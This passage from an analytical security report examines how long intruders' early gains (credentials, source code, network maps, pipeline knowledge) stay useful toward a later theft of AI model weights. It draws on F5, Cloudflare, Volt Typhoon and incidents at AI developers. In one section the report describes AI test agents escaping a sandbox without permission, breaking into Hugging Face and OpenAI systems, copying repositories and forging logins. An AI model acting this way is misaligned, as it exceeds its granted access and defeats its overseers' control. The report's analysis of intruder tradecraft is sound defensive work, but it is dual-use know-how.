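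Earlier that month, *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices* (Markovic, 2026) described hackers hiding a backdoor in the memory of BIG-IP devices, where scans of stored files would miss it. In November, F5 fixed six more critical flaws, according to *F5 Warns 6 Critical BIG-IP Flaws Can Crash Traffic in Specific Setups* (The Hacker News, 2026).

No public evidence appears to tie any of this to the 2025 theft. The timing of the September attacks is as consistent with an attacker who had never seen the code as with one who had studied it for a year, because a product that guards so many networks attracts people who look for flaws without stolen code.

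The F5 case therefore fails the last part of the three-part test, which requires proof that the thieves used what they took. Thefts of source code may almost always fail this part. Using a stolen key can leave a login or a decrypted file for investigators to trace, as at LastPass, but an attacker who found a flaw by reading stolen code would leave much the same traces as one who found it by testing the software.

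### What source code tells a thief

On the day of F5's announcement, CISA issued an emergency directive. It said the code could give the attacker "a technical advantage", because someone who has it can look for flaws by reading it and by watching it run, then build attacks that exploit them. FedRAMP, the government programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, quoted the directive in *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) and gave cloud providers one week to patch or otherwise protect their F5 devices.

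F5's customers already had BIG-IP in compiled form, so a determined attacker could study it without stealing anything. Source code makes this easier, because compiling usually strips out the programmers' comments and many of the names they gave to parts of the program. A thief learns far more by stealing the source code of software that was never released, such as the code that runs an AI developer's training clusters, because outsiders have no copy to study.

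Code can also contain secrets, such as the plain-text credentials and the encrypted storage key in LastPass's repositories. CISA's warning about credentials concerned F5's customers. An attacker who broke into a BIG-IP device could use the credentials embedded there to move through the customer's network.

Stolen source code can also reveal the names of internal systems. A program that reads from a database needs the database's location, so its code or settings usually include an address or an account name. Attackers can therefore use the code as a partial map of the network. This map may be more accurate than an official diagram, because a wrong address would make the program fail, while an outdated diagram can go unnoticed for years.

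### Old code and new models

Until recently, the main limit on what a thief could get out of stolen code was labour. Few people are good at finding flaws, and a large product contains more code than a small team can read carefully. AI models remove much of this limit, and a thief can run each new model over the same files. A 2027 model might find a flaw that nobody could find in 2025.

OpenAI's technical report on an incident in July 2026 gives some idea of what models can already do. One of its tests, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can discover and exploit flaws in software. Models had produced a correct answer at least once for 700 of the 898 tasks, and some of the other 198 may be impossible. The count of 700 may be somewhat too high, because some agents (models working through a task with tools) looked for the answers online.

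Better evidence comes from software that nobody had prepared as a test. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product that stores and distributes software packages, while OpenAI was running it in its research environment. The release notes for a repaired version credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026). Models can therefore find new flaws in a widely used product, but this case doesn't show how many more each generation finds, so it is still an inference that hoarded code is growing more valuable.

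Better models could also reduce the value of stolen source code for products on sale. If a model can find flaws in compiled software almost as easily as in source code, an attacker can get a copy of BIG-IP and search that instead. This would not apply to an AI developer's internal software, which isn't sold.

Defenders can use the same models. Since the July incident, OpenAI has used its own to look for weaknesses in its important infrastructure. Defenders also have some advantages. F5 has all of BIG-IP's current code, while the intruders have an old copy of part of it. Each repair makes that copy less useful, at least against organisations that install the repair.

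Stolen source code is most useful to an attacker when its owner has stopped maintaining it. FedRAMP told cloud providers to disconnect F5 devices that had passed the end of support. An AI developer often rewrites its training code, so flaws found in a stolen copy may soon be gone from the version in use. But the copy also shows which outside products the developer depends on and may keep using for years.

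### Hugging Face: a network explored over a weekend

The incident in OpenAI's report also shows how AI can make other stored information less valuable. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. From July 8, agents using these models reached the internet without permission and looked for answers to the exercises. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because it seemed a likely place to find them.

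Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs 17,613 actions between July 9 and 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) divides them by day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping a sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Moving through clusters and the network |
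| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source control |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

On the busiest day, the agents took an action every 11 seconds on average. The day spent mainly on reconnaissance accounted for about 6 percent of the total, though the agents kept exploring on other days.

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one of Hugging Face's automated workers to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and copied four private source code repositories. One agent used a stolen credential to list about 54 destinations inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. An intruder with a network map stolen a year earlier might have started with a similar but less accurate list.

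An intrusion two months earlier was similarly fast. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* (2026) describes an attack that the security firm Sysdig observed on May 10. The attacker went from exploiting a flaw in one public server to stealing a database in less than an hour. Sysdig believed an AI agent led the attack once the attacker was inside.

AI also makes lost access easier to replace. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over its Artifactory server in late June. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable routes. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and a day later agents were on the internet again. They then found more previously unknown flaws in the same product.

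### Fast, but not quiet

A stored map can save a thief time and help the thief avoid attention. Fast reconnaissance also saves time, but it doesn't provide the same help in avoiding attention. OpenAI reports that the agents made various unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones. A monitoring system should notice the failed attempts.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, connected the signals and exposed the intrusion. But by then the agents had moved through several clusters over a weekend. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

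OpenAI had an earlier warning and didn't act on it fully. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Investigators found that the agents had taken over Artifactory only after the agents' heavy use made it fail on July 4. An intruder's noisy activity helps protect a company only if someone responds before the intruder has finished. If responders are quick, a thief who already knows which systems to avoid still has an advantage over one who has to try everything.

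Moving quickly inside the network also doesn't make a large file easier to remove. One private file the agents copied was 731 megabytes, and the Kimi K3 weights are about two thousand times larger. A thief who reaches the weights in 13 hours may still need weeks or months to copy them out slowly enough to escape notice.

Hugging Face is also an imperfect stand-in for an AI developer's most protected systems, because it processes datasets from strangers as part of its business, and this gave the agents their way in. But on July 19 the agents also gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research environment, so the weakness was not confined to Hugging Face.

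That second break-in is a small example of an early theft helping a later one, even for agents that could break in within days. Agents using a different unreleased model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. They used it to forge an administrator's login and regain control of the server. OpenAI said the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could make new credentials whenever they wanted.

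### Which yields gain and which lose

AI changes the value of each yield differently:

| Yield | Likely effect of AI on a stored copy |
|---|---|
| Network maps | Lose most of their time-saving value, but still help a thief avoid alarms |
| Ordinary credentials | Lose some value where agents can quickly find others |
| Signing keys | Keep their value until the company replaces them |
| Source code | Gains value, most of all if the software changes slowly |
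| Mail and documents | Gain value, because models make them quick to search |
| Employee identities | Unclear |
| Pipeline knowledge | Keeps the part that takes weeks of observation to learn |

Ordinary credentials are becoming less scarce. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a single public dataset, without breaking into anything. Companies can also replace stolen credentials quickly. When OpenAI reported credentials it had found to Hugging Face on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. A credential that gives rare access, such as permission to read complete weights, would still be worth stealing early if it stayed valid.

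AI makes stolen mail more valuable because reading it used to take so long. If the SVR took seven million emails from SolarWinds, as the SEC alleged, one person spending a minute on each would need about 58 working years to read them. Hugging Face used an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July intrusion, and said this took hours rather than the usual days. It ran an open-weight model on its own computers, and a thief could do the same with stolen mail without showing it to an AI company. AI also makes it much easier to find passwords and remarks about unfixed problems that a human reader would have missed.

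We can learn little about employee identities from the July incident, because the agents broke in through software and exposed credentials without needing to deceive anyone. At LastPass, the hard part was finding out which engineers held the keys. A model could probably identify them faster from stolen code and mail, but the thief would still have to compromise one of them.

Some knowledge of the pipeline takes time to collect however fast the intruder works, much as the SVR had to wait for SolarWinds' next release. To hide a transfer of stolen weights in ordinary traffic, a thief has to know what that traffic looks like over several weeks, including when researchers usually move large files. Using more AI agents doesn't shorten that wait, so an intruder who has already spent those weeks inside keeps that advantage.

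An intruder who expects to have capable agents later therefore has less reason to spend a long time mapping a young AI developer's network. Copying the company's code and email, then leaving, would carry less risk of discovery, and better models could search the files later. But an intruder who left could not watch the training pipeline run or replace keys that the company rotated.

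## Cloudflare, 2023, and Volt Typhoon: how long the gains last

An intruder who copies a company's credentials and leaves can use them only until the company replaces them. In October 2023, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had to replace thousands of credentials after attackers broke into one of its suppliers. It missed four, and a month later an intruder used them to get into its internal systems. Cloudflare then spent about six weeks trying to make everything the intruder had seen useless, and published a detailed account of the work.

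### Four credentials out of thousands

The supplier was Okta, which manages employee logins for other companies. On October 18, 2023, Cloudflare found that attackers had taken an authentication token from Okta and used it to enter Cloudflare's Okta system. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the security team had contained the attack and that it had not affected customers' information or systems. OPM had given a similar reassurance after its first theft.

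The attackers had also obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. According to the company's post-mortem, *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, February 2024), Cloudflare meant to rotate them all but left out one token and three automated service accounts because staff wrongly believed that nothing used them. The token let an outside program connect to the system that held Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database. One account had administrator rights over the bug database, another gave access to the source code, and the third gave access to a cloud environment that had no access to anything sensitive.

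If staff had been right that the four credentials were unused, they could have switched them all off without breaking anything. Unused credentials are the easiest to cancel, but people tend to see them as the least urgent. Microsoft's forgotten test account stayed active for much the same reason.

The intruder started trying the credentials on November 14, 27 days after Cloudflare discovered the Okta attack. The intruder failed to log in to Okta and Cloudflare's dashboard, but on November 15 used the token and the administrator account to get into the wiki and the bug database. The next day the intruder created a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's and would have kept working even if Cloudflare had disabled the stolen one. After a break of several days, the intruder returned on November 22, the day before Thanksgiving.

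Cloudflare's monitoring raised an alert the following afternoon, two minutes after the intruder gave the stolen account extra rights. Staff disabled that account within 35 minutes and found the fake employee 48 minutes later. By then the intruder had installed a program on the server, and the intruder's last known activity came nearly 19 hours after the alert.

### What the intruder read

Prince and colleagues give unusually exact counts of what the intruder opened:

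| Material | Opened | Total held | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets in the bug database | 36 | 2,059,357 | About 1 in 57,000 |
| Wiki pages | 202 | 194,100 | About 1 in 960 |
| Source code repositories | 120 | 11,904 | About 1 in 100 |

The intruder searched the wiki for terms such as "secret", "token" and "remote access". Intruders can do much of their mapping with a company's own search tool. The tickets covered unfixed weaknesses, the rotation of secrets, ways around two-factor authentication, and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. A thief holding credentials from that breach would have wanted to know which ones the company was replacing.

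The intruder packed 76 of the 120 repositories into archives ready for copying. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the archives had left its network, but treated them as stolen. Almost all 76 repositories concerned backups, logins, remote access, or the running of the global network. Cloudflare believes a state was responsible and wanted lasting access to that network. The intruder's choice of repositories and lack of interest in customers' data fit this explanation.

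The intruder also tried to reach a server connected to a data centre in São Paulo that Cloudflare had not yet put into service. The attempts failed, although Cloudflare admits it was not enforcing one of the access rules there. An unfinished site is a sensible target for a patient intruder because fewer people use it and might notice anything odd, and staff do not yet know what normal activity there looks like. An AI developer building a cluster for its next model is exposed in this way for months.

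### The price of cancelling the gains

Cloudflare's response, which it called Code Red, ran from November 27 to January 5 and occupied much of its technical staff, including many outside the security team. The company rotated every credential used in live systems, more than 5,000, and physically separated the test systems from the rest. It examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder, and wiped, reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It also returned the São Paulo equipment to the manufacturers and replaced it, even though their specialists found nothing wrong with it.

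Staff also searched the bug tickets and source code for stray passwords and checked the 76 repositories for exploitable flaws. A few repositories contained encrypted secrets, which Cloudflare replaced immediately even though the encryption was strong. LastPass had left its encrypted storage key in use in the same situation, and an intruder soon obtained the means to decrypt it.

Cloudflare did not publish the financial cost of its response. Little of the work invalidated anything the intruder is known to have had, which was four credentials, some encrypted secrets and a few hundred documents. Cloudflare did the rest because it could not be sure that this was everything. The security firm CrowdStrike, which investigated separately, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, so most of the work served to give Cloudflare certainty.

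That was still worth doing, because a company that replaces only the credentials it knows were stolen is relying on having identified all of them. OPM expelled one intruder but missed a second who had a valid login, and Cloudflare had just learned that replacing all but four of several thousand credentials was not enough.

An AI developer without a valuable model has less reason than Cloudflare had to stop most of its engineering for six weeks, because it has few customers to reassure and its competitors will not wait. But the same clean-up would take much less work at a small company with a few hundred credentials than it would three years later, so the best time to undo an early intruder's gains is while the company is small, even though doing so seems least worthwhile then.

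### What new passwords could not cancel

Cloudflare wanted to ensure that anything the intruder had accessed "would no longer be in use". A company can do this with passwords, keys and hidden programs. It can partly do this with source code by repairing flaws before the intruder finds them.

The same approach doesn't work for the network's design, because Cloudflare would have had to build a different network. Separating the test systems changed the layout a little, but Prince and colleagues describe no wider redesign. The intruder presumably still knows how the company manages its machines, makes its backups and checks who is logging in. Wiki pages and tickets usually carry their authors' names, so the intruder probably also learned who looks after remote access and secrets. The post-mortem doesn't list names among the losses, and Cloudflare could not have replaced its staff in response.

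It is hard to say how useful this knowledge was. Cloudflare has published much of its source code and writes openly about its methods, so an outsider could have learned part of it without breaking in. After Code Red, the intruder would have had to find a new flaw or trick another employee before using the knowledge, because the access gained through the Okta breach was gone. In the six-step theft of model weights, a full credential rotation takes away the thief's identity but leaves most of what the thief knows about the layout.

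### Volt Typhoon: footholds that last for years

Cloudflare's intruder had about nine days inside, while Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that breaks into American utilities, telecoms companies and transport operators, has had years. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published in early 2024 with other American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes the group's methods. The American agencies had seen signs that it had kept footholds in some victims' networks for at least five years.

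U.S. agencies judged with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis or war. If they are right, this is early access on a national scale, gained before the intruder wants to use it. But no such attack has happened, so no later act can be traced back to the stolen material, and the case cannot pass the three-part test. It is still useful as evidence of how a patient intruder keeps early gains usable.

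Before breaking in, Volt Typhoon studies the victim's network, security measures and key technical staff, including how those staff usually behave. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours. Once inside, it tries to obtain an administrator's login and then copies the account database, the central file that lists every user, their groups and their scrambled passwords. The group can then work out passwords on its own computers, where the victim can't see the attempts.

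After that the group does very little except come back and copy the database again. CISA describes one victim where the group probably copied it from three servers over four years, and another whose database it copied twice in nine months. At a third, an outside investigator saw the group collecting credentials at regular intervals. It also went back to individuals, taking one network administrator's browsing history and, about four months later, the passwords saved in the same browser and the key that decrypts them.

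The group also took diagrams and documents about control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and electrical substations. At a water utility, it moved between servers for nine months before reaching one beside the control systems. That server held saved connections that may have led to treatment plants, wells and a substation.

As far as the advisory shows, Volt Typhoon copied the diagrams once and the account databases repeatedly. This would make sense if the group had considered how long each would stay accurate, since a utility may keep the same switchgear for decades while an employee may change a password next week. The evidence is thin, though, because the examples come from different victims and the investigators may not have seen every visit.

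Some of the victims were small organisations with limited security that provided services to larger ones. Young AI developers also have limited security, but they may become valuable targets themselves.

### Why copying again defeats routine rotation

Suppose a company makes everyone change their password every 90 days, on staggered dates. If a thief copies the account database once, the stolen passwords will work for another 45 days on average, and none will work after 90 days.

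The company has to repeat the whole rotation each quarter, but a thief who can return can copy the database again and get every current password. Routine rotation doesn't remove the thief's ability to read the new passwords. The second theft also takes less work than the first, because the thief already knows where the database is and which accounts can read it.

In one of CISA's cases, the group returned after nine months. Under a strict 90-day password rule, it would have had no working passwords for the last six of those months. So either it had another way in, such as a router flaw, or some of the passwords had not changed. The second is quite likely, since companies often exempt software accounts from rules they apply to people.

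Rotation works if the company removes the intruder and replaces everything at the same time. CISA tells victims to assume Volt Typhoon has the entire account database. It advises them to disconnect the network from the internet if they can, then reset the passwords of all user and local accounts. Victims need to reset the account whose password signs the network's login tickets twice, because the system stores the previous password as well as the current one. If the intruder has altered any network devices, the victim must also change the keys that control them.

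A company needs to cut off an intruder's access before changing passwords, because an intruder who can still read the database can collect the new ones too. LastPass found this when its intruder took the replacement access keys from an engineer's vault. Few companies will disconnect from the internet on suspicion of an intrusion, which is partly why such intruders keep their access for so long.

Copying an account database also risks exposing the thief, because it can leave distinctive entries in a server's logs. Some of these entries last longer than ordinary security records, and CISA lists the ones to look for. Volt Typhoon deletes logs selectively to hide its activity, but a thief still runs this risk with every new copy.

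### Visits of a few hours

Newer research suggests that Volt Typhoon has found a way to reduce the main drawback of a live foothold, the risk of discovery. *Silent Train* (2026), by the telecoms company Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, draws on three years of tracking a hidden network of hijacked routers and other devices through which the group reaches its victims. The team has notified hundreds of organisations.

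The group links several hijacked devices into a chain, uses it to reach one victim, then discards it. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) reports that the hackers often stay for only hours or minutes, erase their traces, and may return to the same victim later through a different chain. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, told Kapko (2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*) that sessions averaged about four hours and that the group could assemble a new chain in under two minutes.

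An intruder can therefore keep a foothold while almost never connecting. Someone who visited for four hours every nine months would be connected for just over five hours a year. This is only an illustration, since it combines the length of one group of sessions with the interval from a different case, but it shows how little time may be enough to keep stolen credentials current.

Horka also disagreed in part with the 2024 advisory, which said that the group's behaviour did not fit traditional espionage. He told Zetter that his team had seen the group take documents on military operations and network structure, as well as credentials for long-term access, and he thought it was both spying and preparing for conflict. The distinction hardly matters for a later thief of model weights, because the same files can serve both espionage and sabotage.

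American authorities disrupted the group's earlier network of hijacked routers in early 2024, but Lumen had already seen the replacement in use in November 2023. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* reported a new warning about such networks from CISA and agencies in Britain, Germany, Japan and other countries. Attackers who lose a route into a network still have the passwords and diagrams they copied, and in this case the disruption did not stop the return visits either.

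Most attackers can't work this way. Lumen links the group to four confirmed campaigns and one likely campaign that exploited flaws the software makers did not yet know about, all in platforms for managing networks and devices. *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on one such campaign, in which malware stole keys from a Cisco product that companies use to manage their networks. Cisco's researchers tied it to infrastructure that overlaps with Silent Train, which is weaker than a firm attribution. If the link is right, the group was renewing its access with keys to the network itself, which are far more useful than any one employee's password.

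The number of networks the group can still enter is unknown. Horka warned that his team's observations were not a complete count. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected. The start date is uncertain too. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021, but the advisory's "at least five years" puts the oldest footholds in early 2019 or before. SolarWinds also had to date its intruders' arrival months earlier after a longer investigation.

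### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

Volt Typhoon is an extreme case. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers a wider range of intrusions, drawing on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that the firm carried out in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who gain access by getting hired under false identities.

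The 14-day figure mostly reflects criminal break-ins. Extortionists have to announce themselves to get paid, and in 44 percent of ransomware cases the victim first heard of the break-in from the attacker. The espionage figure of about four months is the one that applies to a patient thief of weights. That is long enough to map a network and perhaps to watch a training pipeline, but far shorter than the years that might pass between an early break-in and a model worth stealing.

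However, Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody found and that it investigated, so an intruder who has been inside since 2021 and remains undiscovered isn't in the median. The longest cases are also the hardest to date. Intrusions that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, but many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so investigators often can't see how or when the intruder first got in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that this backdoor routinely survives standard clean-up because it sits on network devices that security software does not cover. Both problems make the published figure for espionage too low, though nobody knows by how much.

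Mandiant's data also suggest that criminals are saving early access for later less often. Some gangs specialise in getting in and pass their access to others who carry out the extortion. The median time between the first break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which suggests that the two gangs now arrange the hand-over in advance instead of offering the access for sale afterwards. An earlier compromise was the starting point for 30 percent of ransomware attacks in 2025, double the share in 2024, so minor break-ins do lead to major ones. But a gang that passes on its access in seconds has no interest in waiting years for a company to become valuable. Waiting seems to be mainly something states do.

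### How long stolen credentials keep working

Credentials are the only one of the six yields whose lifetime the sources measure on a large scale. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans public code on GitHub. It retested the credentials that it had found and confirmed as working in 2022. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025 and more than 64 percent in January 2026.

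GitGuardian's online summary, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), gives the share of leaked credentials that still worked, by year of leak: 64 percent for 2022, 66 for 2023, 70 for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Almost a quarter of the 2025 leaks had already stopped working, although some had been public for only a few months. By contrast, the 2022 group lost only about six percentage points during 2025. Owners who replace a leaked credential mostly do so early, and a credential that still works after a year tends to last. If the 2022 group kept shrinking at the same rate, half of its remaining credentials would still work in seven or eight years.

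These numbers do not apply directly to an AI developer. They cover only public code and only credentials that GitGuardian can test. About a tenth of working credentials open nothing important. Public GitHub is also full of hobby projects and abandoned experiments whose owners have no security team. A serious company that knew of a leak would probably do better.

GitGuardian emails programmers when it finds a secret in their public code, and it sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025. People who had been told of a leak, or could have been, still left most of these credentials working, and the victim of an undetected theft gets no such warning.

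Stolen credentials are less useful to a thief than the 64 percent figure suggests. In the Shai-Hulud 2 campaign, malware hidden in software packages collected credentials from thousands of computers. GitGuardian analysed the results from 6,943 of them and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760, or about 11 percent, still worked. The true number may be higher, because GitGuardian can't test every kind of secret. Even so, a good part of what an intruder collects is probably useless from the start, and the long lifetimes apply only to the rest. Automated build machines made up 59 percent of the affected machines, so the build pipeline is one place where an intruder would expect to find working credentials.

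GitGuardian attributes these long lifetimes to the fear of breaking something. The same fear kept Microsoft's old signing key in use. A credential may be stored in build systems, several repositories and the settings of outside suppliers. On the machines in the Shai-Hulud data, each working secret appeared in about eight places. Cloudflare rotated thousands of credentials in a few weeks, but it had to make the job its highest priority for more than a month.

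### Which gains go stale first

The table ranks the six yields by how long they stay useful, from 1 (shortest) to 6 (longest). Only the ranking of credentials is based on measurements. The other rankings are judgements from the cases and assume a fast-growing developer.

| Yield | One-off copy | Live foothold | What makes it stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 1 | 2 | Rotation, expiry, closed accounts |
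| Pipeline knowledge | 2 | 1 | New clusters and rewritten training software |
| Source code | 3 | 3 | Rewriting and repairs |
| Organisational charts | 4 | 4 | Promotions, departures, reorganisations |
| Network maps | 5 | 5 | New sites and redesigned networks |
| Employee identities | 6 | 6 | People leaving the field |

When a thief copies data only once, the stolen credentials lose their value first because they are the only gain the company can cancel completely. This ranking assumes the worst case for the thief, in which the company discovers the theft. If it never does, a good share of the credentials may stay useful longer than the source code, as GitGuardian's figures suggest, and a signing key such as Microsoft's may outlast nearly everything. The value of a stolen credential therefore depends mostly on whether anyone notices the theft.

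Network maps stay useful for a relatively long time because companies add systems far more readily than they remove them. A three-year-old map will lack the newest cluster, but it will probably still be right about the login system and the office network that a thief has to pass through. Organisational charts go out of date faster at a company that doubles its staff every year. Employee identities last longest because the people on those charts mostly remain in the industry.

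An intruder with a live foothold can refresh credentials, code, charts and maps in a short visit, so they are never older than the last visit. Pipeline knowledge takes weeks of watching to collect, so a four-hour visit isn't enough. Staying away, as Volt Typhoon does, protects the foothold but leaves the intruder without current pipeline knowledge, which would help most in getting a very large file out unseen. An intruder who stays and watches, as the SVR did at SolarWinds, can keep that knowledge current but runs a greater risk of discovery.

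Even if a one-time copy never went out of date, it would lack the accounts and the cluster that the developer created later, but an intruder who can return will find them.

An intruder can also lose live access without warning. When the company finds the foothold and replaces everything at once, the intruder is left with only the copy made on the last visit, and the credentials in that copy are the first part to become useless.

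## AI developers, 2022–2026: what intruders have taken so far

Several AI companies have had intruders, and a few have lost things that someone waiting to steal weights would want. Nobody has publicly documented an intruder staying inside an AI developer for years, as Volt Typhoon did in American infrastructure.

### The record on weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The closest case since then emerged in autumn 2026 at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs open models for other businesses. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company found that intruders had reached some customers' secrets, datasets and "incomplete" model weights.

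"Incomplete" could mean that the models had not finished training, or that the intruders reached only some of the files. A partly trained model will usually run, though less well, while a model with missing files may not run at all. The weights belonged to customers, who use Fireworks mainly to run and adapt open models, so much of what the intruders reached was probably based on files that anyone can download. The break-in was confirmed and reached weights, but apparently not weights that a leading developer was trying to keep secret.

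Harris and Harris, researchers at Gladstone AI, reported that insiders allege states regularly steal weights. The lack of confirmed cases doesn't refute this, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. Companies can also take a long time to learn what an intruder reached. In its first notice, in October, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. It found such evidence a month later.

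Unnamed sources are still thin support for a claim as strong as regular theft. Intruders would have had to move very large files past the monitoring of several companies repeatedly, without any company confirming a case or any government charging anyone with it. A few undetected thefts would fit the public evidence much better than a steady stream.

The defences probably would not have stopped a determined state. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, rates the leading developers at roughly SL3, the level RAND designed to stop criminal gangs and insiders. That is slightly better than Thiergart's guess a year earlier. The essay also credits Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with limiting how fast data can leave its network. Anthropic enforces the limit in the network, whereas RAND's SL4 would require enforcing it in hardware, but the limit still lengthens the slowest step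 of a theft.

### Weights that left with permission

RAND's 2024 report on model weights includes leaks from Meta and the French developer Mistral, but neither was a break-in. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had received it early.

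In both cases the recipients had permission to hold the file, so they could leak it just by breaking a promise, without having to get into a network, find the storage or hide a large transfer. Early access would not help with a leak like this, except perhaps by showing a spy which recipients to approach. The leaks also show that a developer loses control of its weights once it shares a copy, however good its own defences are.

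Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, also began with authorised access. American prosecutors said that between 2022 and 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account while working on an AI business in China. The documents described Google's AI chips, the data centres that use them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one model. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

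Ding took documents about Google's pipeline and something close to a network map. The case against him concerned their value to a competitor, and nobody has suggested that anyone used them to break into Google. But an outsider would have learned a great deal from them about how Google trains and stores its models, and Ding collected them for about a year using only tools an ordinary employee has.

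The table lists what intruders and insiders are known to have taken from AI developers and their suppliers, and what is known to have leaked by accident. It omits the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

| Incident | Yield | Known later use |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Pipeline knowledge, network maps | None against Google |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff conversations about the technology | None |
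| Impersonation of an Anthropic employee, February 2026 | An employee's identity | Attempt to deceive a policy analyst |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Source code of a released product, by accident | None |
| Mercor, a supplier to AI developers, by April 2026 | A small piece of a network map | Finding a restricted Anthropic model, according to one source |
| Mistral, May 2026 | Source code | Similar code on sale in September |
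| OpenAI, June 2026 | An employee's login, source code | None; the intruders reported it |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Credentials, customers' data, incomplete weights | Entry to customers' storage |
| Cursor, October 2026 | Credentials, source code, mail | A tampered product |

### OpenAI, 2023: an intruder among the staff's messages

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* briefly mentions the incident. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, reporting that the hacker had read an internal forum where employees discussed the company's latest work, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

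According to the newspaper, OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but made no public announcement, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. OPM reasoned similarly in 2014, when its director said that an intruder who had copied system manuals had taken nothing important.

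OpenAI may well have been right about the hacker. But in its decision it judged the harm by the fact that no customer data was taken, and a weight thief would have wanted the staff's conversations far more. It is not known whether anyone on the forum mentioned anything like the unrepaired flaw that Gladstone AI's source said OpenAI had described in its chat channels.

The New York Times reported that after the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government from stealing its secrets. He later wrote the best-known argument for protecting AI developers early.

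The case fails the three-part test because there is no sign that anyone used the messages afterwards. The messages have probably lost much of their value. OpenAI has replaced its early-2023 clusters and models several times, so an intruder who read about them then would know little about where the company keeps its weights now. The names of the people discussing the work would have remained useful longer, as long as those people stayed at the company or in the field.

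### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a guessed address

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. These included Apple, Google, Microsoft and about 40 others, which were to use it to secure their own systems. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum started using it without permission, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

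The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model looks for information about unreleased models and runs bots that search public websites for details developers have left there by mistake. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's source on how the group reached Mythos. One member had permission to use some of Anthropic's models through contract work for a company that evaluates them. The group guessed the new model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. The source said a recent data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps several leading developers train their models, had revealed that format.

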